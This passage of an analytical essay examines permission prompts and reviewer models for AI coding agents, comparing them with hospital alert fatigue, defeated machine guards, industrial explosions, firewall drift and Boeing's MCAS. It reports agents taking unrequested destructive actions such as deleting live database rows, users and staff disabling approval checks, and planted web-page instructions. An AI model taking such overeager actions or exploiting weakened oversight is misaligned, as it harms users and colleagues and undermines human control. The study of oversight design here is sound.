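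Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tested the first of these on its own. In January 2014, it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. When an interaction alert appeared alone, so the researchers could tell what the doctor was responding to, acceptance rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%.

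Even this small rise may not reflect better attention, because doctors may always have accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, and the researchers couldn't separate the two in the earlier period. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so seeing fewer interaction alerts doesn't seem to have made doctors more attentive to other warnings. Doctors erased 175 orders in response to a lone interaction alert, down from 398 in the earlier period. Whether this harmed patients depends on how many of the missing alerts mattered, which the study didn't measure.

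The way Bayview displayed its alerts probably explains part of the disappointment. They appeared together in one window, in the same font and colour regardless of the danger, when the doctor tried to sign a batch of orders. The window named only the categories of drug involved, and the doctor had to press a button to see which drugs they were. By then the doctor had already chosen the treatment, much as a user who sees a permission prompt already has half-finished work waiting.

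Labelling alerts by severity may not be enough either. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. Those who wrote more prescriptions accepted fewer alerts. The evidence for ranking is therefore strongest where the ranks change what the software does, so that it blocks the worst cases, interrupts the doctor for the middle ones, and doesn't interrupt for the rest.

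Someone also has to assign the ranks. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel found no agreement on how many levels there should be. The companies that sell drug-interaction databases don't know the patient, so they rate a generic case, as a vendor does when it classifies `rm` for all its customers. One panellist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor could easily prescribe something else, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By the same reasoning, `rm -r old-exports` deserves more scrutiny than its danger alone would suggest, because the agent could instead move the folder to a holding area for a month.

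### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean they click by reflex, but careful users would approve about as many. OpenAI's reviewer model denied 7 of 720 requests to leave the Codex sandbox. If those 7 were the only harmful ones, a perfect judge would approve 99% of the requests and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which seems to be more than danger alone would require, probably because they also refuse harmless commands they didn't want.

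A high override rate can be misleading. At one teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the system classed as "very severe". When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The prescribers were mostly right to override alerts that the system had mostly misclassified. A single pair of drug types caused 49.8% of the alerts, whereas the control-room standards call for action when the ten most frequent alarms together exceed 20%. Correcting the rule for that pair could have removed almost half the interruptions.

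A person can judge most cases correctly and still miss the ones that matter. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers examined alerts on patients' current prescriptions and judged that only one in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. The other ten either didn't matter for that patient or concerned a problem doctors were already dealing with. In the case that did justify action, the doctor had taken none, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

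To test whether people still judge each request, researchers need requests that they know should be refused. These are rare in ordinary use, and a dangerous command that a user approves may never be discovered. Researchers can solve both problems by planting a dangerous command for every tester to review. A careful person would refuse it, so each approval counts as a miss.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

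Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew it was a study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate would be between about 12% and 16%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, so the remaining cases can be calculated.

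| | Reviewer model blocked | Reviewer model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A common proposal is to use a reviewer model and keep a person as a backup. By these figures, if either could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. Of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, the testers refused about 5%, well below their average refusal rate. The commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too. A backup who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than these testers, who had to spot them among many others.

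The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like alarm fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

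The early figure is more striking than the decline. Testers missed about five in six even at the start of a session, before the prompts could have tired them. Some may have brought the habit from months of using similar tools. Others may not have recognised the danger or cared what happened to a practice project. Fatigue within the session can explain the drop from 17% to 5% but not the low starting point, so an operator who cut the number of prompts to a handful might only bring the detection rate back to 17%.

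The 13.6% figure may not reflect ordinary users. Anthropic designed the study and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing at stake and knew less about which files mattered. They all did one kind of task, and people may read a request to send money more carefully than a shell command. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can tell whether the few who said no were discerning or just cautious.

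Other features of the design should have raised the testers' detection rate. They knew someone was watching, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Real overeager actions are harder to spot because they have some connection to what the user asked for. Even if having something at stake tripled the detection rate, people would still miss nearly 60% of the commands.

The frequency of danger probably matters too. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and people with a conventional prompt refused 45% of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a user who expects trouble half the time has a reason to keep checking.

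Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, judging how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

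### What falling attention does to the case for a prompt

Under the rule p × H × d > c, the lower the chance of catching harm (d), the more harm must be at stake to justify a prompt. At the edge of the Codex sandbox, a one-minute interruption was worthwhile above about two hours of possible harm if the user caught 90% of harmful actions. The threshold rises to about ten hours at the testers' early catch rate of 17%, and to about 34 hours at 5%.

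On the shared drive, the prompt still passes. With a 5% chance that the deletion is a mistake and 40 hours of work at risk, the expected loss without any check is 120 minutes. An attentive user reduces that to 12 minutes, plus the minute the prompt takes, but a user who catches only 5% of mistakes reduces it to 114. Because the rule compares a prompt with no check, a prompt that prevents almost no loss can pass. A reviewer model that caught 89% of mistakes would leave about 13 minutes of expected loss, or about 20 if it missed 17%, the miss rate Anthropic measured on real overeager actions.

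Prompts also take less time as attention falls, because someone who doesn't read a prompt can dismiss it in two seconds. At two seconds each, prompts at the sandbox boundary with a 5% detection rate save more time than they take, on average, once the possible harm exceeds about an hour of lost time. By this measure, they look better than prompts that the user reads carefully. Ineffective prompts may survive partly because each takes so little time that nobody has a strong reason to remove it, and because an organisation can still cite the approval as evidence of oversight.

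The rule can also include the damage that one prompt does to the next. Let k be the amount by which an extra prompt lowers the detection rate for later ones, and L the total expected harm (p × H, added up) that those later prompts guard against. The extra prompt is then worth showing only if:

p × H × d > c + k × L

If detection falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, k is about 0.0024. If the only serious action later in the session is the deletion on the shared drive, L is 120 minutes, and each needless prompt before it adds about 17 seconds of expected loss to the minute it wastes. The expected loss equals the wasted minute only when L reaches about seven hours. On these figures, most of the harm from an unnecessary prompt is the interruption, unless something very valuable is at risk later on. But the calculation counts only fatigue within one session. If months of needless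 prompts have already lowered detection from 60% to 17%, the true k is much higher.

### Brandwine's argument and the case for fewer prompts

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, says that someone approving an agent's routine actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports Brandwine's comparison to an emergency room nurse, who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine argues that if people can't stay alert when a life depends on it, they won't do so for an agent's routine actions.

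Amazon's alternative is to restrict what agents can do and keep people accountable for them. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further policies narrow those privileges to suit the task and the user's intent. Each agent also has its own identity, so logs record that it acted on behalf of a particular employee. The employee who deployed the agent remains responsible for an outage even if they didn't approve the step that caused it. IBM has similarly warned that relying on a human in the loop for approval can amount to "liability laundering", in which the person who clicked takes the blame for a system that someone else designed.

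The hospital evidence and Anthropic's experiment both support Brandwine's premise, but the alternative still requires somebody at Amazon to decide which actions are destructive, which is hard to do in advance. Responsibility also encourages people to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't recover last year's client reports once they are lost.

Amazon itself has not given up human review. Three months before Brandwine's remarks, it was dealing with a run of failures on its retail website, including four high-severity incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, traces one failure to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to do extra reviews of changes made with AI help, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved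 AI directly.

The two positions can be reconciled. A senior engineer who reviews a finished change sees a whole piece of work, has the relevant expertise and isn't waiting to resume another task. A user answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon has none of these advantages. In *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, the blogger ppb1701 replies to Brandwine that people are bad at watching near-identical events for hours, but that this doesn't make them bad at judgment. If so, the remedy is to ask less often and about things that need human judgment.

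The evidence for that remedy is mixed. Bayview removed most of its interaction alerts, but attention to the remaining ones rose little, and Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many prompts. But doctors at the hospital with ranked alerts heeded moderate warnings almost three times as often, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained what the action would do. Similarly, when Microsoft reduced the number of User Account Control prompts, users didn't become more selective, but the redesigned prompts were easier to understand.

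Reducing the number of prompts therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The remaining prompts also have to look different from routine questions, appear before the user is committed, and explain what is at stake. For the shared drive, a prompt could list the client reports by name, show when a colleague last opened them, and offer to move the folder instead of deleting it. Where an operator already knows the answer should be no, a hard stop like the hospitals' works better because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

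## Why people bypass safeguards

A hard stop works only while it is switched on. Factory workers bypass the switches on safety doors, and users of coding agents start sessions in bypass mode. When this leads to an accident, the safeguard may have been blocking work that people had to do. Whoever decided what it should stop is then partly at fault, even though carelessness is the easiest explanation.

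### Defeated guards in German factories

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), published by Germany's accident insurers, was the first study of why workers defeat machine guards. It surveyed 940 people, mostly safety inspectors and engineers. On average, respondents estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. These figures are informed guesses, since nobody inspected a random sample of machines.

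The experts linked tampering mainly to unusual work. When asked where tampering was necessary, they named troubleshooting 423 times and machine setup 372 times, but automatic operation 143 times. A guard that causes no trouble during production can get in the way when someone has to watch moving parts to find a fault.

Inspectors documented 202 cases of tampering and asked the machine operators about them. Some machines had operating modes that required defeating a guard. In other cases, the guard blocked the view or slowed the work, and workers often faced no consequences for removing it. The operators rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. The operators may not have understood the danger, but the inspectors may also overestimate the danger of any one machine because they see more accidents than most operators do.

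DGUV, the umbrella body of the accident insurers, ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022. According to its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which is a share of devices, because a machine with six guards counts as defeated if a worker disables one. (A press release on DGUV's website wrongly reported the 37% as a share of machines.) The first survey also covered only metalworking. In the second, the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines, so the two surveys don't show whether tampering has become rarer.

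About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a person breaks a beam and otherwise leave the work area open. Workers apparently object less to protection that interferes less with their work.

Management also matters. The survey compared companies where superiors tolerated tampering, at least sometimes, with companies where they didn't.

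| | Superiors tolerate it | Superiors don't tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with temporarily defeated safeguards | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies that had an accident because of tampering | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Temporary tampering, in which a worker restores the guard after a task, was common in both groups. Permanent tampering was almost twice as common where superiors tolerated it. This suggests that the machine's design explains much of the temporary tampering, while permanent tampering depends more on what the boss will accept. The evidence is only suggestive, because respondents volunteered through trade fairs and social media, and those who knew about their managers' tolerance may have known more about tampering overall.

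Some of the encouragement came from manufacturers. About a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards, usually during installation or testing. A few said machines had arrived with a substitute part for bypassing the door switch.

### Estimating the incentive to defeat a guard

An interlock is a device or program that prevents a machine from acting unless a safety condition holds. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes a method for predicting which interlocks people will bypass. IFA, the insurers' research institute, developed the method and explains it in *A new app* (2018). The standard has since changed, and the current British edition is BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

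The assessor lists every operating mode and every task that someone does behind the guard. For each task, they ask whether the mode permits it and whether a person can do it with the guard working. They also consider what the person would gain by defeating the guard, such as higher output or a better view. Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster from a maker of safety equipment, gives the scale as 0 for no benefit, + for minor and ++ for substantial. Even a minor benefit counts as an incentive. If nobody can do the task without defeating the guard, IFA considers the machine unsafe, whatever the other ratings.

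*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a bagging machine at one company that had a conveyor behind an interlocked gate. Workers sometimes had to adjust the conveyor's speed. As a worked example, the table applies the standard's method to this task and two others. The benefit ratings are illustrative.

| Task | Possible with the interlock working? | Faster if defeated | Better view if defeated | Result |
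|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling bags | Yes | 0 | 0 | No incentive |
| Clearing a jam | Yes, with the conveyor stopped | ++ | 0 | Strong incentive; make stopping and restarting quicker |
| Adjusting the speed | No, because opening the gate stops the conveyor | ++ | ++ | Unsafe; provide another way to do the task |

The study used a longer list of 72 possible incentives and rated the probability of bypassing during the speed adjustment as high, its top level. One reason it listed was that the machine had no suitable operating mode, so workers had to remove the safeguard.

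Telling workers to leave the gate alone would not solve this, because they would still have to adjust the speed. According to *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019), a machine that people must set up while it is running with a guard open should turn off automatic control, slow down where possible, and move only while the worker operates an enabling device. With such a mode, the answer in the last row becomes yes, and the worker is safer than with a defeated gate and a conveyor at full speed.

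The same guard can create different incentives for different tasks. At another company in the study, the incentive to defeat an interlocked enclosure around a conveyor was rated high for clearing jams but only moderate for weekly cleaning. A lathe guard that protected other team members from flying metal received a low rating, with no recorded incentive to defeat it. People will apparently leave a safeguard in place for someone else's benefit if it doesn't hinder their own work.

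The method depends on honest answers from people who know the machine, and it measures the motive to tamper better than the opportunity. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) warns manufacturers that people may defeat a guard even when they gain little, if doing so takes little time or material. Otto thinks blaming individuals rarely helps, but also doubts that design alone can always prevent tampering. A machine may run for 20 years or more, long enough for even a minor obstruction to become annoying.

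### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died. The standard account is a 1993 investigation by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently did not consider faults in that software. The Therac-20 turned out to contain one of the same programming errors, but its hardware had shut the machine down before anyone was hurt, which AECL did not know when it designed the Therac-25.

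When the Therac-25 paused a treatment, the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator could resume by pressing a single key, P, and could do this up to five times before the machine required a full reset. These pauses were frequent and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days. Operators had also been told in training that the machine's many safety features made an overdose virtually impossible.

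In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator noticed a mistake in the treatment settings and corrected it in less than about eight seconds. The software missed part of the correction because it was made so quickly, and the patient received a huge overdose. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been far too low. The operator pressed P to continue. The patient received a second overdose and died five months later.

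It is hard to call the operator careless for using a key that AECL had provided, when the error message was meaningless and the reading suggested too little radiation. Speed also mattered, because AECL had simplified data entry after operators complained that it took too long, and the fault affected operators who had become fast at it. This was alarm fatigue with a badly designed remedy, a single keystroke that dismissed both trivial and lethal faults.

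### Formosa Plastics, 2004

On 23 April 2004, an operator at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, bypassed a working interlock and opened the bottom valve of a full reactor, releasing vinyl chloride, the highly flammable gas used to make PVC. The explosion killed five workers and severely injured three. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what probably happened.

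The operator was cleaning reactor D306 and went downstairs to drain it, but seems to have gone by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. Its bottom valve would not open because an interlock held it shut whenever the pressure exceeded 10 psi, and the pressure was about 70 psi. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty and the reactor held only cleaning water, so they connected an emergency air hose directly to the valve and forced it open.

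The hose was meant for emergencies. If a reactor overheated, operators were supposed to connect it to an empty one to relieve the pressure. This would also avoid venting gas into the air, which the company would have had to report. But the interlock blocked the transfer under those conditions, so the plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, added hoses with quick-connect fittings. These let operators bypass the interlock at any time, not only in emergencies.

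Anyone on the lower level could use the hose to bypass the interlock. A supervisor had to authorise it but didn't have to be there, and nothing warned other workers that it had happened. Asking for help was inconvenient because operators downstairs didn't normally carry radios and the reactor's status was available only upstairs. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it eliminated the group leaders who used to help with such problems, leaving one shift supervisor for the entire plant.

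Borden had assumed operators would follow the procedure. Hazard reviewers in 1992 recommended replacing the hose system with one that needed a supervisor's key, and having the supervisor watch, but the company did neither. Reviewers in 1999 recognised that emptying an operating reactor could be disastrous, but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as sufficient protection. In February 2004, an operator used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of an operating reactor by mistake. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new design. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on one, and the explosion came three weeks after the deadline.

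The interlock correctly blocked the operator both times, but without showing why. Managers would therefore have been wrong to treat the February bypass as a complaint that the interlock was too strict. A pressure gauge beside the valve might have shown the operator that they were at the wrong reactor. A stricter rule about permission might have made no difference to someone who thought the tank held water.

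A bypass can also weaken a stronger safeguard. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, the bottom valves had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and one for the control room operator. Company policy required the control room operator to hand over the key without leaving the control room, so that someone was always there. In May 2005, the control room operator handed over the key, and the cleaning operator unlocked the wrong reactor. Because one person ended up with both keys and nobody else looked at the reactor, the second lock did not provide a second check.

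After the explosion at Illiopolis, Formosa's other PVC plants required a manager to sign a written permit for every interlock bypass and name alternative safeguards. Someone also had to reconsider the bypass every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion. A saved allow rule in a coding agent usually has no signature, alternative safeguard or expiry date.

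### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. It killed two workers and injured eight people, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, a pesticide, in hot solvent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), staff should have filled it with clean solvent and heated it before adding any methomyl. Instead, they bypassed safety devices meant to enforce this order and added the methomyl first. Equipment problems earlier in the process had left far more methomyl than usual in the mixture, and the reaction overwhelmed the vessel's emergency vents.

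The people who bypassed the interlocks were restarting the unit after a long shutdown. Bayer had installed a new control system but hadn't properly tested it or trained the staff to use it. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* says the company restarted the unit too early because it was under pressure to resume production. Bypassing the interlocks was mostly for the company's convenience. As in the German surveys, people bypassed the safeguards during unusual work, when the plant most needed them.

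Bayer's designers seem to have assumed that staff would leave the interlocks on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) recommended that the company specifically consider intentional bypassing in its hazard analyses, which would have been unnecessary if it already did so. If analysts count an interlock as protection without considering who might turn it off and why, they may overestimate how well the plant is protected during a restart.

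In each of these cases, someone at the controls made a mistake, but other people had already made it easier by removing hardware, supplying a hose or starting the unit before it was ready. The cases can't show how often people bypass interlocks without harm, because investigators write reports about accidents.

### Allow rules and bypass mode

Unlike the factory surveys, coding agents provide data on what users actually did. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published several figures, with different denominators, on how users had been avoiding permission prompts.

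| Figure | What it is a share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 | Users who had manually created a shell allow rule |
| 62% | Users | Those who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Sessions that started in bypass mode |

Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for an interpreter, such as `python` or `node`, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The first reading seems more natural because the total, 48%, is so close to the 49.5% of active users who wrote rules. It would mean that about 97% of rule-writers had a very broad rule. On the second reading, slightly under half of them did, or about 24% of all active users. Either way, at least roughly a quarter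 of active users had removed the check from almost everything an agent can do on the command line, in at least one project.

The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines different choices. Someone who once exempted `npm test` counts the same as someone who always uses bypass mode. The 25% describes sessions, so frequent users affect it more. If a tenth of users always chose bypass mode and each started three times as many sessions as other users did, they could account for the entire 25%. Some of these sessions may also have run on disposable virtual machines, where a bad command could do little harm.

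Anthropic says the share of users with allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth must eventually slow, because at that rate the share would reach 100% within a year. A saved rule stays until someone deletes it, so the share of users who have one tends to rise even if people write new rules at a constant rate. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming less careful.

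Convenience causes drift without anyone choosing a looser policy. Adding a rule that skips approval prompts saves time immediately, but deleting it brings the prompts back and may only prevent an accident that might never have happened.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving a percentage, that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command that begins with the word `python`. Commands allowed this way run outside the sandbox and without a prompt. One employee had allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start another copy of itself in bypass mode. People who work at an AI company presumably know that a Python program can delete files, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

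The ISO 14119 method offers a better explanation. If a user wants an agent to work overnight with manual approval, the agent stops at the first approval prompt and waits until morning. The user can't do the task without defeating the safeguard, which is a design fault by IFA's test, whatever the user's attitude to risk. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. Nuro, which Anthropic presents as a customer example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews their work in the morning.

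During the day, the same task is possible but slow. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests than others. Some of the difference is probably due to which users choose auto mode, but even a fraction of it would count as a substantial benefit (++) from avoiding prompts.

Auto mode and Auto-review resemble the special operating modes that Otto recommends for machines. They let work continue under a different kind of protection, so users have less reason to remove protection altogether. Gusto, another of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action, so the engineers still had a working check, although Anthropic doesn't say how many blocks were correct. Anthropic has also stopped charging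 subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation, which removes a small financial reason to turn it off.

### Convenience for one person, risk for another

A badly designed safeguard can explain why someone wants to bypass it, but not why they think the risk is acceptable. Part of the answer is that they may not bear it. The rule p × H × d > c counts all the harm from an action, whoever suffers it. If the user bears only a share s of the harm, a prompt is worth answering from their own point of view only when:

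p × H × d × s > c

On the shared drive, there is a 5% chance of a mistake, with 40 hours of work at risk. A user who catches 17% of mistakes therefore prevents about 20 minutes of expected loss by answering the prompt. If answering takes a minute, the team as a whole clearly benefits. But if colleagues would bear 95% of the loss, the user's own share of the benefit is also about a minute. A purely self-interested user would hardly care whether the prompt stayed, even though it saves the team about 20 times as much time as it takes.

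Most people care about their colleagues, so the formula exaggerates the problem. It also fits factories less well, because a worker who bypasses a machine guard often risks their own hand, while the company gets much of the benefit from faster production. This may explain why superiors tolerate tampering. Permanent tampering also endangers people who don't know about it. At Illiopolis, the operator and four other workers died, and at Institute, the two who died had gone to find out why the pressure was rising.

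The two explanations call for different responses. If many people bypass the same safeguard during the same task, an organisation should first ask whether they can do the task without bypassing it. The high rates of tampering during troubleshooting and of `python` rules in coding agents both look like this kind of problem. Discipline alone would probably make people hide the bypass. But if people leave a safeguard off after finishing the task, or when a convenient and safer alternative exists, better design helps less. The organisation then needs to make the bypass harder and give the decision to someone accountable for the people at risk.

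A bypass is therefore a good reason to review a classification, but not to loosen it automatically. On the shared drive, a user's broad deletion rule might show that the agent asks too often about test output. The operator could move the test output to a separate folder where the agent can delete freely, while still requiring approval to delete the client reports. The user would then see fewer prompts without putting their colleagues' work at risk.

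Auto mode's new default partly tests the two explanations. If the share of sessions that start in bypass mode falls well below 25%, many users were probably avoiding the prompts rather than oversight itself. Users who still choose bypass mode on their ordinary machines would be harder to excuse, because auto mode would rarely interrupt them.

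## How a classification goes wrong while nobody changes it

A classification can fail even if nobody bypasses it. The saved allow rule for `rm -r old-exports` was reasonable until a colleague started filing client reports in the folder.

That rule went wrong because the system around the action changed. The action itself can also change. `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, so an edit to the project can turn a harmless command into one that wipes a database. The threat can change too. Letting an agent read any web page became riskier when attackers began planting instructions in web pages.

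### Security policy drift

Computer security staff have long had the same problem with firewalls, which use a list of rules to decide what network traffic may pass. Someone asks for a new rule when a service can't get through, but after the company retires that service, the rule blocks nobody, so nobody asks to remove it. Temporary exceptions last for the same reason. If an administrator opens a connection for a contractor's two-week project, it stays open after the contractor leaves unless someone remembers to close it.

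Staff who change jobs collect permissions in a similar way. An employee who moves from purchasing to accounts will complain on the first day if they can't open the payment system, but has no reason to report that they can still add suppliers. They can now create a supplier and pay it, a combination the company might never have granted on purpose. An agent running under that employee's account can also do both.

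*Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) checked 84 firewall rule sets, collected from companies between 2003 and 2005, for 36 kinds of error that violate well-established practice. In 42% of the rule sets, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing and related services, which several internet worms had used to spread. More than 60% had a rule that let some group of machines use any service at any destination.

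More complex rule sets had more kinds of error. For one of the two brands studied, Wool multiplied the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then added the number of machines and groups that the rules could refer to. Across both brands, the relationship was roughly:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with the median values for that brand (79 rules, 4 connections, and 572 machines and groups) has a complexity of 888, which predicts about 14 kinds of error. A firewall ten times as complex would have about 22.

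Wool's study shows that longer lists tend to have more holes, whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that administrators become more careless as the list grows. Wool counted each kind of error once, so a longer list has more chances to include each kind even if people write every rule with equal care. The companies had also bought software to audit their firewalls, so they may have had worse problems than most. Wool looked at each firewall only once, so the study can't show that the errors built up over time.

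Newer firewall software didn't help. An earlier study by Wool had found slightly fewer errors in newer versions, apparently because the vendor had improved its default settings. The later study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and found no such improvement. Coding agents probably have the same limitation, since a vendor can ship better defaults in an update, but users' saved allow rules usually survive it. (Claude Code's auto mode is a partial exception because it suspends the broadest ones.)

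Wool recommends adding a small, separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to the main one. The equivalent for agents would be a short list of allow rules for each project. Codex does the opposite when it saves approvals in one file that covers all of a user's projects.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) was too high. A flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

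Two official reviews reconstruct how this function passed certification, and they agree on most of the important points. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

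Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing design, which changed how the aircraft handled. In a steep, high-speed turn, the pilot's control column offered less resistance than regulations required. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version worked only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

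Engineers rate each way that an aircraft system can fail, from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable. It rated another MCAS failure as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, its safety assessment multiplied the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range:

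10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself was therefore allowed a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times higher than the headline figure suggests. The panel considered this a non-standard use of the 1 in 1,000 figure, which it believed was meant for choosing flight tests. The rarity of a manoeuvre also offers little protection against a broken sensor, which can report a steep angle during an ordinary climb.

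The ratings also affected how many sensors MCAS needed. Under general FAA guidance, no single component failure should have catastrophic results. But Boeing hadn't rated an unwanted MCAS activation as severe enough to require a backup, so MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

There was evidence against this rating from the start. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The company recorded the slow response in successive versions of an internal document but never shared it with the FAA.

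### Who had the authority to classify it

Under a long-standing arrangement, the FAA lets some Boeing employees approve certification work on its behalf. They are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays their salaries. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. These employees generally had to try to resolve concerns inside the company before taking them to FAA engineers.

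Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unremarkable, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing employee with FAA authority approved the plan.

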